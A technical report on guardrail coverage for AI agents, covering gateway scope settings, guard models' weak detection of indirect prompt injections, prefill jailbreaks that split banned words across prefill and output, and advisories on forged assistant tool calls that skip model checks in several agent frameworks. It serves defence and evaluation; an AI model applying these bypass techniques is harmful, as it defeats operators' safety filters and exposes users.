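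These rules make the scope of a check explicit, but operators can still leave gaps. Every guardrail rule has to name its action, and Jinno's attempt to write a single rule for all actions failed. A rule covering two model targets took effect, but it blocked even harmless requests to one of them. Jinno solved this by writing a separate rule for each target.

The gateway's enforcement mode blocks every action without a "permit" rule, so Jinno added one that permits everything. With such a rule, a new tool works as soon as someone adds it, but nothing checks its content until it has its own guardrail rule. Operators can avoid this by permitting tools individually and adding each tool's permit and guardrail rules at the same time.

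The gateway calls InvokeGuardrailChecks to get its scores, so it has the same three kinds of check. Its default thresholds are 0.2 for harmful content and 0.4 for prompt attacks. A log-only mode lets operators see how their traffic scores before they block anything.

### agentgateway's changed default

The open-source proxy agentgateway can use Bedrock Guardrails with models from any provider. It sends text to the guardrail in a separate call, so it can include fields that Converse skips. Its documentation shows how this coverage changed during 2026.

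Agentgateway 1.3, announced on 17 June (Maniak, 2026, *Agentgateway v1.3.0*), had no documented way to choose what a guard reads. Agentgateway's *About guardrails* then described only checks on requests and responses in general. By 8 November, the release edition of its *AWS Bedrock Guardrails* said that a request guard reads the system prompt and ordinary message text by default. It also described a scope setting that let Bedrock Guardrails and one other type of guard read tool content.

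As of 4 December, the development edition of agentgateway's *AWS Bedrock Guardrails* adds tool results to the default scope, so the guardrail would read the museum's page without extra configuration. The new default probably belongs to a version after 1.6, because agentgateway's *Release notes* for 1.6 list several changed defaults but not this one. Operators who don't know which default their version uses should set the scope explicitly.

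The December edition of agentgateway's *About guardrails* lists five types of guard that accept a scope setting and four values for it: SystemPrompt, Messages, ToolInput (tool call arguments) and ToolOutput (tool results). Setting a scope replaces the default, so an operator who sets only ToolInput to add arguments turns off the checks on the system prompt, messages and tool results. To check all four in a request, the operator has to list all four. None of the values covers tool definitions.

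Even under the new default, guards don't check tool call arguments. To stop a tool call before the application runs it, an operator needs to add ToolInput to the response guard, which by default checks only message text. A request guard would catch the call too late. According to agentgateway, masking part of an argument can also produce invalid JSON, the format many APIs use for arguments. Rejecting the call avoids this.

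The scope setting has no effect on requests that agentgateway doesn't recognize as conversations. Before version 1.6, it recognized a model request by the end of its URL, so a path such as /tenant-a/v1/messages worked. Version 1.6 requires an exact match and forwards other paths to the provider as passthrough traffic, without running guards. An upgrade could therefore turn off all checks for a service that uses a prefix like /tenant-a. The operator can prevent this by declaring the prefix in the llm.pathPrefix setting.

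## Guard models trained on user and assistant messages

A filter that receives tool results may still offer little protection if it has no suitable way to represent them. Many guard models have this problem because a tool result is neither a user's prompt nor a model's response. *FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual task of guard models as labeling a prompt, or a prompt with the model's response, as safe or unsafe.

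### How Llama Guard classifies a message

Llama Guard is a series of guard models from Meta. For each check, software inserts the conversation into a fixed prompt with a list of hazard categories and an instruction to assess one side of the conversation. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Llama Guard* lists 14 categories for Llama Guard 3, from violent crimes (S1) to code interpreter abuse (S14). The model answers "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the codes of the violated categories.

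LlamaIndex is a toolkit for building language model applications, and its *llama guard moderator* add-on assembles such a prompt. It labels messages "User" and "Agent" alternately, starting with "User", based only on their position. The prompt ends with an instruction to assess the safety of whichever role the last message received. Llama Guard therefore assesses the user if the conversation ends with a question and the agent if it ends with a reply, so the same model can serve as both an input filter and an output filter.

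Labelling by position works for an ordinary chat, but not for an agent. If the application passes this code all the messages from the agent that looks up a museum's opening hours, the code labels the question "User", the tool call "Agent", the museum's web page "User" and the answer "Agent". When the page arrives, the guard model is prompted to judge whether the user is safe, although the user wrote only the question. If the application also includes the system prompt as the first message, every label moves by one, and both the user's question and the web page are labelled "Agent".

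### Tool messages without a tool role

Fomin (2026) explains in *When Benchmarks Lie* that Llama Guard 3's template requires user and assistant messages to alternate. The template has no system role and can't represent a tool result, so an operator who wants to check the museum's page must first put the tool message's text into a user or assistant message.

The simplest option is to drop it. The rest of the conversation then fits the template, but the guard model never reads the page.

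Relabelling a web page as a user message gets its text to Llama Guard, but the model will then assess the page as if a user had typed it. The operator may also have to merge messages to keep the roles alternating, for example when several tool results arrive in a row.

If the operator does neither, the check may fail with an error. Promptfoo's *LLM Guardrail Benchmark Lies*, a catalogue entry about Fomin's paper, states that the template raises an error when it receives a tool message. Fomin doesn't mention this error, so operators should test the version they use. An application that fails open lets traffic through when the filter errs, so the page reaches the model unchecked. One that fails closed blocks it, so the museum agent stops working after its first tool call.

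The missing role matters less for tool calls, because the assistant produces them and Llama Guard can assess them as output. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) reports that Llama Guard 3 caught 88% of unsafe tool-use outputs and wrongly flagged about 18% of safe ones. These figures don't show how well the guard handles text that a tool returns, because they cover only what the model produces.

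### Three ways to miss a tool result

A guard model can miss a harmful tool result for three reasons:

- The text never reaches the classifier, because the application drops the message or fails open after an error.
- The text reaches the classifier in a format unlike its training data, such as a web page labelled "User" or a long block of JSON.
- The text arrives in a familiar format and the classifier misjudges it.

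Only missing text is strictly a coverage gap. The other two are recognition problems. An unfamiliar format may require a different template or more training data, while misjudged text requires a better classifier or a different list of categories.

An operator can tell the cases apart by logging the exact text the guard model receives. LlamaIndex's code accepts custom categories, so a test could use a harmless one, such as "mentions of marmalade". The operator first confirms that the guard flags such a sentence in a user message, then puts the sentence on a test page for the agent to fetch. If the log doesn't contain the sentence, there is a coverage gap. If the log contains it but the guard still returns "safe", the operator can submit the page's text on its own as a user message. If the guard flags the text this time, that suggests the format caused the miss, while another "safe" suggests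 that the guard misclassifies the text itself.

### Where the 7 to 37% detection rates come from

Llama Guard 3 and Prompt Guard 2 detect only 7 to 37% of indirect injections (prompt injections in outside content) and tool-use attacks. Prompt Guard, also from Meta, is a small classifier that looks for attacks on the model rather than harmful topics. Its first version had separate classes for jailbreaks and indirect injections, and *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) recommends Prompt Guard particularly for third-party content.

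The figure comes from Fomin, who works at the security company Zenity. He combined 18 public datasets into a benchmark of about 105,000 samples, 47% of them malicious. He used it to test the 86-million-parameter version of Prompt Guard 2, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3, and Llama 3.1 8B, a general model that he prompted to act as a judge.

He compared all three with his own classifier, an activation probe that applies logistic regression to the internal activations of Llama 3.1 8B while that model processes the conversation. Fomin trained the probe on all the datasets except one, tested it on the one he had left out, and repeated this for each dataset. This test is stricter than the usual one, in which training and test samples come from the same datasets. The probe's AUC (the probability that it ranks a random malicious sample above a random harmless one) was 0.996 under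 the usual test and 0.912 under the stricter one.

| Method | Indirect injections detected | Tool-use injections detected | Harmless samples flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 37.3% | Not tested | 0.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 27.4% | Not tested | 3.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B as judge | 7.1% | 21.5% | 4.4% |
| Activation probe | 66.7% | 99.2% | 6.8% |

The 7% figure is therefore for the judge, not for either guard. In the abstract of the paper's first version, Fomin gives 7 to 37% for all three methods and adds that the two guards "cannot evaluate" tool injection. Promptfoo applies the whole range to the two guards and extends it to tool-use attacks, although Fomin did not measure either guard on those attacks. The correct range for the guards is 27 to 37%, and it covers only indirect injections.

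Promptfoo also attributes these rates to the guards' architecture, including Llama Guard's lack of a tool role, but the data don't support this. Fomin tested the guards on indirect injections from two datasets. BIPIA adds instructions to emails, code and tables, and LLMail consists of emails with injections in the body. In BIPIA's samples, the injected text is in the user message, which both guards can read, so the guards received the text but misclassified it. Input length doesn't explain Prompt Guard's results either, because Fomin split long inputs into chunks of 512 tokens and used the highest score.

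*Can Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Be Detected and Removed?* (2025) reports that Llama Guard 3 reached an accuracy of at most 39.11% on documents with injected instructions. The most likely reason is that prompt injection is not one of the model's 14 categories. For example, a hidden instruction to mention marmalade is an injection, but "safe" is the correct label because the instruction fits none of those categories.

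The missing tool role explains the two empty cells in the table only because of how Fomin ran the test. The tool-use samples come from the InjecAgent dataset, which puts the injection in a tool message. For the judge, Fomin rewrote the tool information as readable text inside the user message. He could have done the same for the guards, and Prompt Guard was already receiving each conversation as plain text with role names in front of the messages. An operator who relabels tool results as user messages would be using the guards this way, but unfortunately the study doesn't measure it.

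The judge's score depends heavily on its instructions. In a smaller test with four prompts, its detection rate for indirect injections ranged from 11% to 93%. The prompt that reached 93% also flagged 91% of BIPIA's harmless emails, which makes it useless for an application that reads email. A prompt with three worked examples detected 46% of the injections and flagged 3.5% of the harmless samples.

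The probe detected 99% of tool-use injections, but this is limited evidence for reading conversations in the model's native tool format. Every InjecAgent sample is malicious, and the benchmark's five harmless sources consist of emails and ordinary prompts, so a classifier that flagged every tool result would score 100%. The result also varies with the underlying model, since a probe on Qwen 3.5 2B detected none of the same attacks.

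In Fomin's own results, the probe detected fewer indirect injections than Prompt Guard 2 at an equal rate of false alarms, contrary to his claim. When he set the probe to flag 0.4% of harmless samples, as Prompt Guard 2 does, it detected 20.5% of the injections, compared with Prompt Guard 2's 37.3%. His claim holds for Llama Guard. When both flagged 3% of harmless samples, the probe detected 60.4% of the injections and Llama Guard detected 27.4%.

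### TraceSafe-Bench

A fair test of tool-use detection needs harmless tool conversations as well as harmful ones. In April 2026, Chen, Huang and colleagues released a benchmark with both, TraceSafe-Bench, in their paper *TraceSafe*. They had five models solve tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a test of how well models use tools, and kept only the traces (records of every step) in which the model made no errors.

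They then copied these traces and edited one step in each copy. One function checked whether a certain risk could plausibly occur at that step, and another inserted it. A language model could supply the wording, such as the text of an injected instruction, but ordinary code made the change, so the position of the problem is known exactly. Each edited trace stops at the edit, so the guard has to recognise the danger before the agent's next action takes effect.

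The edits cover 12 risks, with 90 traces for each. The risks include injections in tool definitions and tool results, leaks of personal data or API keys, invented tools and arguments, and misleading tool descriptions. Some are faults rather than attacks. For example, a missing type hint in a tool definition counts as unsafe.

Chen and colleagues tested 13 general-purpose models and 7 specialised guards, though not every model in every setting. The table shows some results for the simplest setting, in which the model outputs "safe" or "unsafe" without being given definitions of the risks.

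| Model | Type | Injected tool results flagged | Personal data leaks flagged | Harmless traces flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 8B | Guard | 2% | 100% | 2% |
| Granite 3.3 8B | Guard | 9% | 68% | 1% |
| Qwen3 guard 8B | Guard | 4% | 40% | 1% |
| Google Cloud's guardrail | Guard | 98% | 98% | 80% |
| gpt-oss-120b | General | 85% | 87% | 35% |
| GPT-5 mini | General | 100% | 100% | 83% |

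Most specialised guards labelled nearly everything safe and most general models labelled nearly everything unsafe, so an operator could use neither to block tool results. GPT-5 mini caught every injection, but it would also have blocked five out of six harmless traces.

Llama Guard flagged every leak of personal data, so it must have received at least the relevant part of those traces. Its categories include privacy but not prompt injection, which fits the gap between its detection rates for these leaks (100%) and for injected tool results (2%). But when Chen and colleagues supplied definitions of the risks, its detection of leaked API keys rose from 35% to 82%, while its detection of injected tool results rose only to 4%. The narrow list of categories therefore explains at most part of the gap.

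The test included AWS's Bedrock guardrail only in settings with definitions. The guardrail flagged all the injected tool results and 36% of the harmless traces, presumably because the test submitted tool content as text that the guardrail checks, rather than in the Converse fields that it skips.

In the simplest setting of *TraceSafe*, only one of the 12 general models, gpt-oss-120b, has a higher overall score than Llama Guard, although the paper's abstract states that general models consistently outperform specialised guards. The overall scores also contain an inconsistency. The paper gives Llama Guard an average of 19% on unsafe traces, but its scores for the 12 risks average 14%. For GPT-5 mini, the figures are 86% and 92%. Some of these averages seem to include the harmless traces by mistake. Correcting them changes the order slightly and gives every model an overall score between 49%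 and 59%, where guessing would give 50%.

The best result came from Qwen3-14B, a general model, using five labels ("benign" and four groups of risks). It correctly classified about 83% of the unsafe traces and 84% of the harmless ones. No specialised guards were tested with these labels, so the result doesn't show whether they are better or worse than general models. Another model, gpt-oss-120b, did worse with five labels than with just "safe" and "unsafe".

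### What predicted success

Chen and colleagues compared the models' scores on TraceSafe-Bench with their scores on other tests. The strongest correlation (0.80) was with a part of RAGTruth that tests for text unsupported by structured data. The correlation was 0.63 with LiveCodeBench, a programming test, and only 0.05 with StrongREJECT, which measures resistance to jailbreaks. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' main difficulty is reading nested JSON and tool definitions, rather than recognising harm.

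This is the best evidence that an unfamiliar format causes misses, but it is indirect. The programming scores come from a public leaderboard for general models, so the correlations may not apply to specialised guards. Performance did not improve steadily with model size from the 1.7-billion to the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3. Accuracy was higher on traces with 15 or more steps than on those with five, perhaps because tool definitions make up less of a long trace. A more direct test would give a guard the same tool result as JSON and as plain sentences and compare its answers.

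### Guards for complete transcripts

Several projects from 2026 train guard models on agent transcripts, which should make the format of tool calls and results familiar to the guards. The projects differ in when the guard gives its verdict. TS-Guard, from *ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues), assesses each tool call before the agent executes it. *StepGuard* (2026) also trains a guard for individual steps, and *UniGuard* (2026) tests a small guard of 0.6 billion parameters on formats absent from its training data.

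StepGuard and UniGuard both test on *ATBench* (2026), whose traces contain user requests, assistant responses, tool calls and tool feedback, so a guard has to handle all of them. But each trace is complete and has only one verdict for the whole run. A high score therefore shows that a guard can recognise a harmful run afterwards, not that it would have flagged the museum's page in time to stop the next tool call. Step-level results like those of TraceSafe-Bench are more useful to an operator who wants to block actions.

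A guard that reads the full transcript can still misjudge it. *TRACE* (2026) presents another guard for long transcripts and gives an example in which a user asks an agent to speed up an assembly line they find too slow. The agent looks up the machine's settings, raises the speed from 5 to 8 and reports success. The benchmark labels this unsafe because changing a machine's speed can be dangerous, but TRACE classifies it as safe. The transcript contains no injected text or unusual tool output, and TRACE tends to underestimate risks when such signs are absent.

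## Assistant prefill and its removal by providers

Guard models treat an assistant message as the model's own output, but some chat APIs let the client write the beginning of the reply and have the model continue it, a feature called prefill. A filter on user messages doesn't check the prefilled text, and a filter on the model's output may not check it either. OpenAI doesn't offer prefill, and Anthropic removed it from its newer models in 2026.

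### How a model continues a prefill

Normally, the chat template ends by opening an empty assistant message for the model to fill. To use prefill, the client ends the message list with an assistant message. The template leaves this message open, so the model continues from the client's last word.

Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, express this as a formula. A model chooses each token with a probability that depends on the request *x* and on the tokens already in the reply. Normally, it chooses the first token from *P*(*y*₁ | *x*). If the client supplies the first *k* tokens, the first one the model chooses is

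*y*ₖ₊₁ ~ *P*( · | *x*, *ŷ*₁, …, *ŷ*ₖ),

where the hats mark the client's tokens. The formula has no term for who wrote them. The model calculates the next token as if it had written the earlier ones itself.

Developers often used prefill to control the format of a reply. Suppose a program asks for three fruits as a JSON list. The model may begin with a polite sentence, which the program can't parse. If the program starts the reply with an opening square bracket, the model will most likely continue with the first fruit. The API returns only the new text, so the program puts the bracket back before it reads the list. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommended prefill for this purpose, and also for skipping introductions and keeping the model in character during role-play.

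### What each filter reads

Suppose an operator bans the word "marmalade". A client asks what people usually call orange jam and prefills the reply with "The usual name is marma", which the model completes by adding "lade".

| Filter | Text it reads | Result |
|---|---|---|
| User messages | The question | Misses |
| Every message in the request | The question and "The usual name is marma" | Misses |
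| The model's output | "lade" | Misses |
| Request and output, checked separately | Both parts of the word, but never together | Misses |
| Request and output, with the prefill joined to the output | "The usual name is marmalade" | Catches |

A prefill has the assistant role but arrives with the request. The user-only filter skips it because of its role, and the output filter skips it because the model didn't produce it. Checking every role closes this gap, but the filter still has to join the prefill and the model's output to recognise a word split between them.

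A split word is an extreme case. More often, the continuation contains whole sentences but lacks context. For example, the prefill may name the topic of a list, leaving the model to supply only the items. A classifier that reads the user's question along with the continuation recovers some of that context.

### Tests on models that accept prefill

The published tests mostly measure whether prefill defeats refusal training. A refusal usually comes in the first few words of a reply, where safety training has its strongest effect. If the client has already written an opening that agrees to the request, the model is less likely to refuse.

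*Sockpuppeting* (Do, 2026) reports a test that the security company Trend Micro published in April 2026. It covered 11 models from four providers, with 420 attempts per model to obtain either malicious code or the system prompt. Attempts succeeded at least occasionally on every model that accepted a prefill. The success rate was highest for Gemini 2.5 Flash, at 15.7%, followed by Claude 4 Sonnet at 8.3%, and lowest for GPT-4o-mini at 0.5%, or two successes.

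Three models had a rate of zero because the API rejected the request before it reached the model. One was Llama 3.1 8B, which Do accessed through Amazon Bedrock. In an earlier study that Do cites, prefill succeeded against the same model up to 77% of the time, so the zero is due to the API rather than the model's training.

The exact percentages deserve some caution. Do's results list only ten models, and the number of attempts doesn't match the test description (14 variants, two goals and 30 prompts per goal would make 840). The results also include no comparison without prefill, so they don't show how much prefill added. Most successes came from variants that combined prefill with other manipulation of the conversation.

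Struppek and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI tested 50 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. They used 179 clearly harmful requests and obtained harmful answers from every model, often with success rates above 95%.

This looks far worse than Trend's results, but the two studies count differently. Do divides successes by attempts. Struppek and colleagues made 115 attempts per request and counted the request as a success if any of them worked. At a rate of 3.3% per attempt, which Do found for one of the Qwen models, 115 independent attempts would succeed at least once with a probability of

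1 − (1 − 0.033)¹¹⁵ ≈ 0.98.

This shows that a low success rate per attempt offers little protection from someone who can keep trying. It doesn't predict either study's results, because real attempts aren't independent and the studies used different requests and mostly different models.

Struppek and colleagues also ran 115 attempts per request without prefill. One version of DeepSeek-R1 still gave a harmful answer to 83% of the requests, so prefill could raise its rate only a little. Several other models refused far more consistently without prefill, and prefill greatly increased their rate of harmful answers. Larger models were generally no more resistant than smaller ones.

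### What the tests show about filters

Neither study shows how often prefill gets past an external filter. Struppek and colleagues tested open-weight models without one. In the other study, Do tested several models through commercial services but didn't report whether a filter was running, so when an attempt failed, the model may have refused or the service may have blocked it.

The FAR.AI study contains some indirect evidence about output filters. Struppek and colleagues had two guard models judge the request and the continuation, without the prefill. In the main results, an attempt counted as a success only if both judges rated the answer harmful. An output filter built from the same guards, with the same instructions and thresholds, would therefore have flagged every answer counted toward the 95% figure.

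The study suggests that a model with badly weakened refusals can still produce text that an output filter recognises, even without the prefill. But such a filter might not catch everything. The study counted an answer as a success only if both judges flagged it, so it can't show how many harmful answers they both missed. It also doesn't measure how often they would block harmless replies.

For reasoning models, the filter would also need to check the reasoning. In successful attacks on several of these models, the harmful content was almost entirely in the reasoning, and the final answer was often a refusal. A filter that checked only the final answer would have let those responses through.

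*Prefill-level Jailbreak* (2025) is an exception because it evaluated defences outside the model. Conventional content filters gave limited protection. A detector that examined how the prompt and prefill work together was more effective, probably because either part can look harmless alone. The paper also reports that adding a prefill raised the success rate of existing attacks by 10 to 15 percentage points.

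### Which APIs reject a final assistant message

Anthropic documents the removal most clearly. According to its *Prompting best practices*, Claude 4.6 models, later models and Claude Mythos Preview return an HTTP 400 error if the last message is a prefilled assistant message. The change began with Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026. By then, structured outputs, a feature that makes the reply follow a format set by the developer, could replace the most common use of prefill. Anthropic's release notes show that the feature entered beta on 14 November 2025 and left beta on 29 January 2026.

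Anthropic removed prefill from its smallest Claude models later. On 7 October 2026, it warned that code written for Haiku 4.5 could fail on the new Haiku 5.5, partly because of this change. Even before these changes, Anthropic didn't support prefill with extended thinking, a mode in which the model reasons before it answers.

Earlier Claude models still accept prefill. The client names the model in each request, so if a gateway allows any Claude model, clients can still use prefill by choosing an older one. Anthropic scheduled one such model, Sonnet 4.5, for retirement on 30 November 2026, but another, Haiku 4.5, was still on its list of current models in late November.

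Anthropic says it removed prefill because newer models follow instructions well enough to make most uses of it unnecessary. OpenAI's reason is safety. Ted Sanders, who works at OpenAI, writes in *All of Ted Sanders's Comments + Replies* that the company disables prefill in its API despite knowing that customers like it. In the forum thread *Unwanted injection into new GPT-4o model system messages by OpenAI*, OpenAI replied that the feature is useful but gets around some of the company's safety training.

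| Model and service | Final assistant message | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.6 and later | Error | Anthropic's documentation |
| Earlier Claude models | Model continues it | Anthropic's documentation |
| OpenAI models on OpenAI's API | No prefill | Statements by OpenAI staff |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on Microsoft Azure | Accepted | Do's test |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash on Google's Vertex AI | Accepted | Do's test |
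| DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.1 8B on Amazon Bedrock | Error | Do's test |

An API can accept an assistant message without the model continuing it. In one of Do's examples from GPT-4o on Azure, the client supplied the beginning of a JSON object, but the model started a new object with a different field, apparently treating the client's text as a finished message. It is also unclear from the OpenAI statements whether OpenAI's API returns an error or does the same as Azure.

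An operator can test how an API treats a final assistant message by sending one that reads "The usual name is marma". If the API returns an error, it rejects the message. If the reply starts with "lade", the model is continuing the message, and if the reply is a complete new answer, the model is probably treating the message as history. Even in that last case, the model reads the client's text, so the filter still needs to check it.

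### Where the text goes instead

Anthropic lists five former uses of prefill and a replacement for each. Most replacements move the text to another part of the request, which affects whether a filter limited to user messages checks it.

| Former use | Replacement | Does a user-only filter read the new text? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing the reply's format | Structured outputs, or a tool with a fixed list of labels | No |
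| Skipping the introduction | An instruction in the system prompt | No |
| Avoiding unnecessary refusals | A clearer request in the user message | Yes |
| Resuming an interrupted reply | The end of that reply, quoted in a user message | Yes |
| Repeating reminders in a long conversation | A user message, or a tool that supplies the context | Only in the user message |

The replacement for interrupted replies improves filter coverage the most because it moves a long piece of assistant text into the user role, which the filter checks. Structured outputs limit the client's control over the reply because a format normally leaves the wording to the model, but they have their own filtering gaps.

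Anthropic's removal of prefill doesn't affect assistant messages elsewhere in the conversation. A client can still invent an assistant reply, add a user message after it and send both.

Agno, a toolkit for building agents, does something similar automatically. According to *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), it now adds a user message whenever a conversation would end with an assistant message and the model doesn't support prefill. The request then succeeds, and the model treats the assistant text as history. If Agno sends the request through a gateway that checks only the latest user message, the gateway checks the message Agno added and skips both the assistant text and the user's real question.

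### Rejecting, inspecting or training

The main advantage of rejecting a final assistant message is that the server only has to check the message's role, not its content, so no wording can get a prefill through. Do recommends this rule and claims that it doesn't affect normal use.

Agents sometimes end a conversation with an assistant message by accident, so that claim is too strong. In *Bug*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user of the coding tool Antigravity reports that sessions with Claude 4.6 models ran normally for several turns and then failed with the prefill error. One session used up 130 credits without returning anything useful. Agno also saw requests fail before it changed its software. Operators should therefore log how many legitimate requests the rule would reject before introducing it.

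Inspecting prefill keeps it available for harmless uses such as the opening bracket. The Gemini API's safety settings have suitably broad coverage. According to Google's *Method*, they apply to both the request contents and the candidate responses, rather than to user text alone. But a filter that checks the two separately can still miss content that is recognisable as harmful only when they are read together.

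Anthropic at one time allowed prefill. When Sanders suggested that it disable the feature, as OpenAI does, someone apparently from Anthropic replied that the company allowed it partly because it believed its Constitutional Classifiers were robust to prefill. These filters check the model's input and output, so they can work even if the prefill overcomes the model's refusal training. The reply included no test results, however, and the findings of *Prefill-level Jailbreak* suggest that an ordinary content filter wouldn't do as well.

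The third option is to train the model to refuse even when its reply already has a harmful opening. GPT-4o-mini's low compliance rate in Do's test suggests that a model can resist most attempts, though no model that accepted a prefill resisted them all. According to Do, instruction tuning (training a model to follow instructions) explains why one Qwen model complied 14 times and another 3 times. The models also differ in size and design, so this is weak evidence.

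Struppek and colleagues found some progress in newer models. Attackers who could use every general strategy succeeded on 75% of requests to Qwen3-Next Thinking, compared with nearly 100% for most other recent models. A strategy tailored to Qwen3-Next Thinking succeeded on 55%, compared with 32% for the best general one. Training also works too late if the model produces harmful text before it recovers, as the reasoning models did.

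Rejecting prefill is the best first step for a service that doesn't need it, because rejection takes little effort and doesn't depend on recognising harm. It covers only the last message, so the operator still needs a filter that reads earlier assistant messages. A service that needs prefill should check the prefill and the model's continuation together before releasing the reply.

### Self-hosted models

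A provider's API rejects a prefill before it reaches the model, which would otherwise continue the text. An organisation that downloads an open-weight model gets the weights without the provider's API. According to Do, none of three common programs for running such models (Ollama, vLLM and TGI) restricts the order of messages by default.

An organisation that hosts a model for other people can add the rule to its own server or gateway, but the rule works only if clients can't reach the model by another route. Some servers also offer a plain completion interface, where the client sends one text instead of a list of messages. These requests have no message roles to check, so the operator should turn that interface off or filter it separately.

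None of this restrains people who run the model on their own computers, because they control the server and can remove any rule or filter. Of the three defences, only training comes with the weights, and they can remove that too. Struppek and colleagues also tested versions of three models whose weights had been edited to remove refusals. Without prefill, these versions gave harmful answers to 78–98% of the requests, roughly the same as the original models with prefill.

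## Forged assistant messages that run tools

A prefill changes what the model writes next, but an assistant message from a client can also contain a tool call. Some agent frameworks have run such calls immediately, without involving the model. In July and August 2026, security advisories described flaws of this kind in Pydantic AI, Amazon Bedrock AgentCore and Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), and a closely related flaw in Langroid. All four makers have fixed them.

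### The agent loop

In the agent loop, the model requests tool calls and the framework carries them out. Suppose a museum has an agent that can refund tickets:

1. A visitor asks for a refund.
2. The framework sends the conversation to the model. The developer can attach a check that runs just before this request.
3. The model applies the refund rules in the system prompt and produces a tool call with the booking number. A second check can inspect the model's response.
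4. The framework runs the refund function, in some cases only after a person approves.
5. The framework sends the result to the model, which writes the reply or calls another tool.

Steps 2 and 3 make up the model's turn. When a tool call is forged, the framework starts at step 4, so the model never applies the refund rules and neither check runs.

Frameworks have a good reason to allow a start at step 4: an agent can then resume after stopping between a tool call and its execution, for example to wait for approval. The last message in its history is a tool call without a result, and running that call is correct. trackr.live's *CoreBreak* describes the code for this in Strands, the toolkit that AWS's examples use, as a legitimate way to resume. It is safe as long as the framework itself produced every message in the history. If the history comes from a client, the client can write the last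 message and so choose which tool call runs.

### How Pydantic AI's protection failed

Pydantic AI is a Python framework for building agents. Its adapters for two kinds of chat interface, AG-UI and Vercel AI, can pass a client's message history to an agent on the server. According to the US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-65975 Detail*, the adapters first clean this history with a function called sanitize_messages. It removes "dangling" tool calls, which have no result yet, so that the agent won't run a call the model never made.

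The same function also empties any system message from the client and then drops it, because the server manages the system prompt by default. Before cleaning, the function recorded which message was last, and it looked for a dangling call at that position. If it then dropped that message, the one before it became last. When that was an assistant message with a dangling call, the agent ran the call without any inspection.

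Each step was reasonable on its own. But the agent chooses its next action from the end of the message list, so dropping an empty message there can change that action, even though it removes only text that the model shouldn't read. The obvious repair is to finish cleaning before looking for the last message. NVD lists the fixed versions, 1.107.1 and 2.5.0, but doesn't describe the patch.

The flaw let a client run any tool registered on the server that didn't need approval, with arguments of the client's choice. Tools marked `requires_approval=True` did not run automatically this way. The damage depended on what the other tools could do, so a forged call to an agent that only looked up opening hours could do little harm. According to NVD, the flaw is most significant for applications that control tool use with checks before or after the model request, because a forged call bypasses both.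 Forging a call would add little if the user could already persuade the model to call the same tool with the same arguments.

OSV, a database of flaws in open-source software, rates *CVE-2026-65975* (2026) as medium severity, 6.5 out of 10. An attacker needs no login, but the rating assumes a low impact on confidentiality and data integrity. The flaw affects releases from 1.88.0 up to the first fix, and from the first beta of version 2 up to the second fix.

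Pydantic AI had at least two other flaws in how it handled client-supplied history. In February 2026, GitLab's *CVE-2026-25580* reported that web addresses in the history could make the server send requests to an internal network and potentially expose cloud credentials. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3693* concerns references to uploaded files. Pydantic AI began to validate these references in versions 1.106.0 and 2.0.0b6, but both releases still had the tool-call flaw.

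Developers who clean a client's history therefore have to anticipate every kind of content that could cause harm. For the file flaw, OSV suggests the simpler workaround of not passing untrusted history to the agent at all. That would also have prevented the tool-call flaw.

### Three similar flaws

AWS's *CVE-2026-18830* (2026) describes the flaw in AgentCore, NVD's *CVE-2026-18236 Detail* (2026) describes the one in ADK, and OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2579* (2026) describes the one in Langroid. The table compares these three flaws with Pydantic AI. The severity scores use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10.

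| Product | What it accepted as genuine | What it skipped | Severity | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pydantic AI | A dangling tool call left in the client's history | The model's turn and the checks attached to it | 6.5 (CVSS 3.1) | Upgrade to 1.107.1 or 2.5.0 |
| Bedrock AgentCore harness | A tool call in the last message of a request | The model's turn and the checks attached to it | 8.1 (CVSS 3.1), 8.6 (CVSS 4.0) | None needed, because AWS now rejects such calls |
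| Google ADK | A confirmation in the session history | Checks on the tool, the need for confirmation and the arguments | 9.3 (CVSS 4.0) | Upgrade to 2.5.0 |
| Langroid | A tool call typed into a chat message | A check on who sent the message | 8.1 (CVSS 3.1) | Upgrade to 0.65.3 |

The two AgentCore scores come from CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-18830* (2026) and OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-18830* (2026). They show that one flaw can score differently under the two versions of the scoring system, so ADK's 9.3 isn't directly comparable with Langroid's 8.1. All of these scores are rough guides for an operator, since a framework's makers can't know which tools its users will connect.

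The **Amazon Bedrock AgentCore** harness is a managed service that runs the agent loop for AWS's customers. A caller had to be logged in to exploit the flaw and could run only the tools configured on that harness. By 31 July 2026, AWS was rejecting any request whose last message contained a tool call from the caller.

AWS's rule allows tool calls elsewhere in the request because some are legitimate. According to trackr.live, AWS lets a client run certain functions itself. The client's next request then contains the model's tool call followed by the client's result, so a ban on all tool calls from clients would block such requests.

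The fix doesn't extend to agents that customers build and run with the open-source Strands toolkit. Strands Agents' *Trusted Message History* confirms that, in Python, if the latest message contains a tool call, the agent runs the tool directly. It treats this as documented behaviour because agents trust their message history, and it makes developers responsible for keeping untrusted content out. trackr.live found the code unchanged in early August and quotes AWS as saying that AgentCore Runtime, where customers host their own agent code, "provides no server-side protection" against such content. An operator who reads that AWS has fixed the flaw may still have an agent that behaves the same way.

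Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) lets developers require a user's confirmation before a tool runs, and Google uses a reimbursement tool as its example. ADK accepted a confirmation without checking whether the tool was registered to the agent, whether it needed confirmation, or whether the arguments matched the original call. Someone who could add or alter events in the session history could therefore forge an approval, or change the amount in a genuine one from 10 euros to 1,000.

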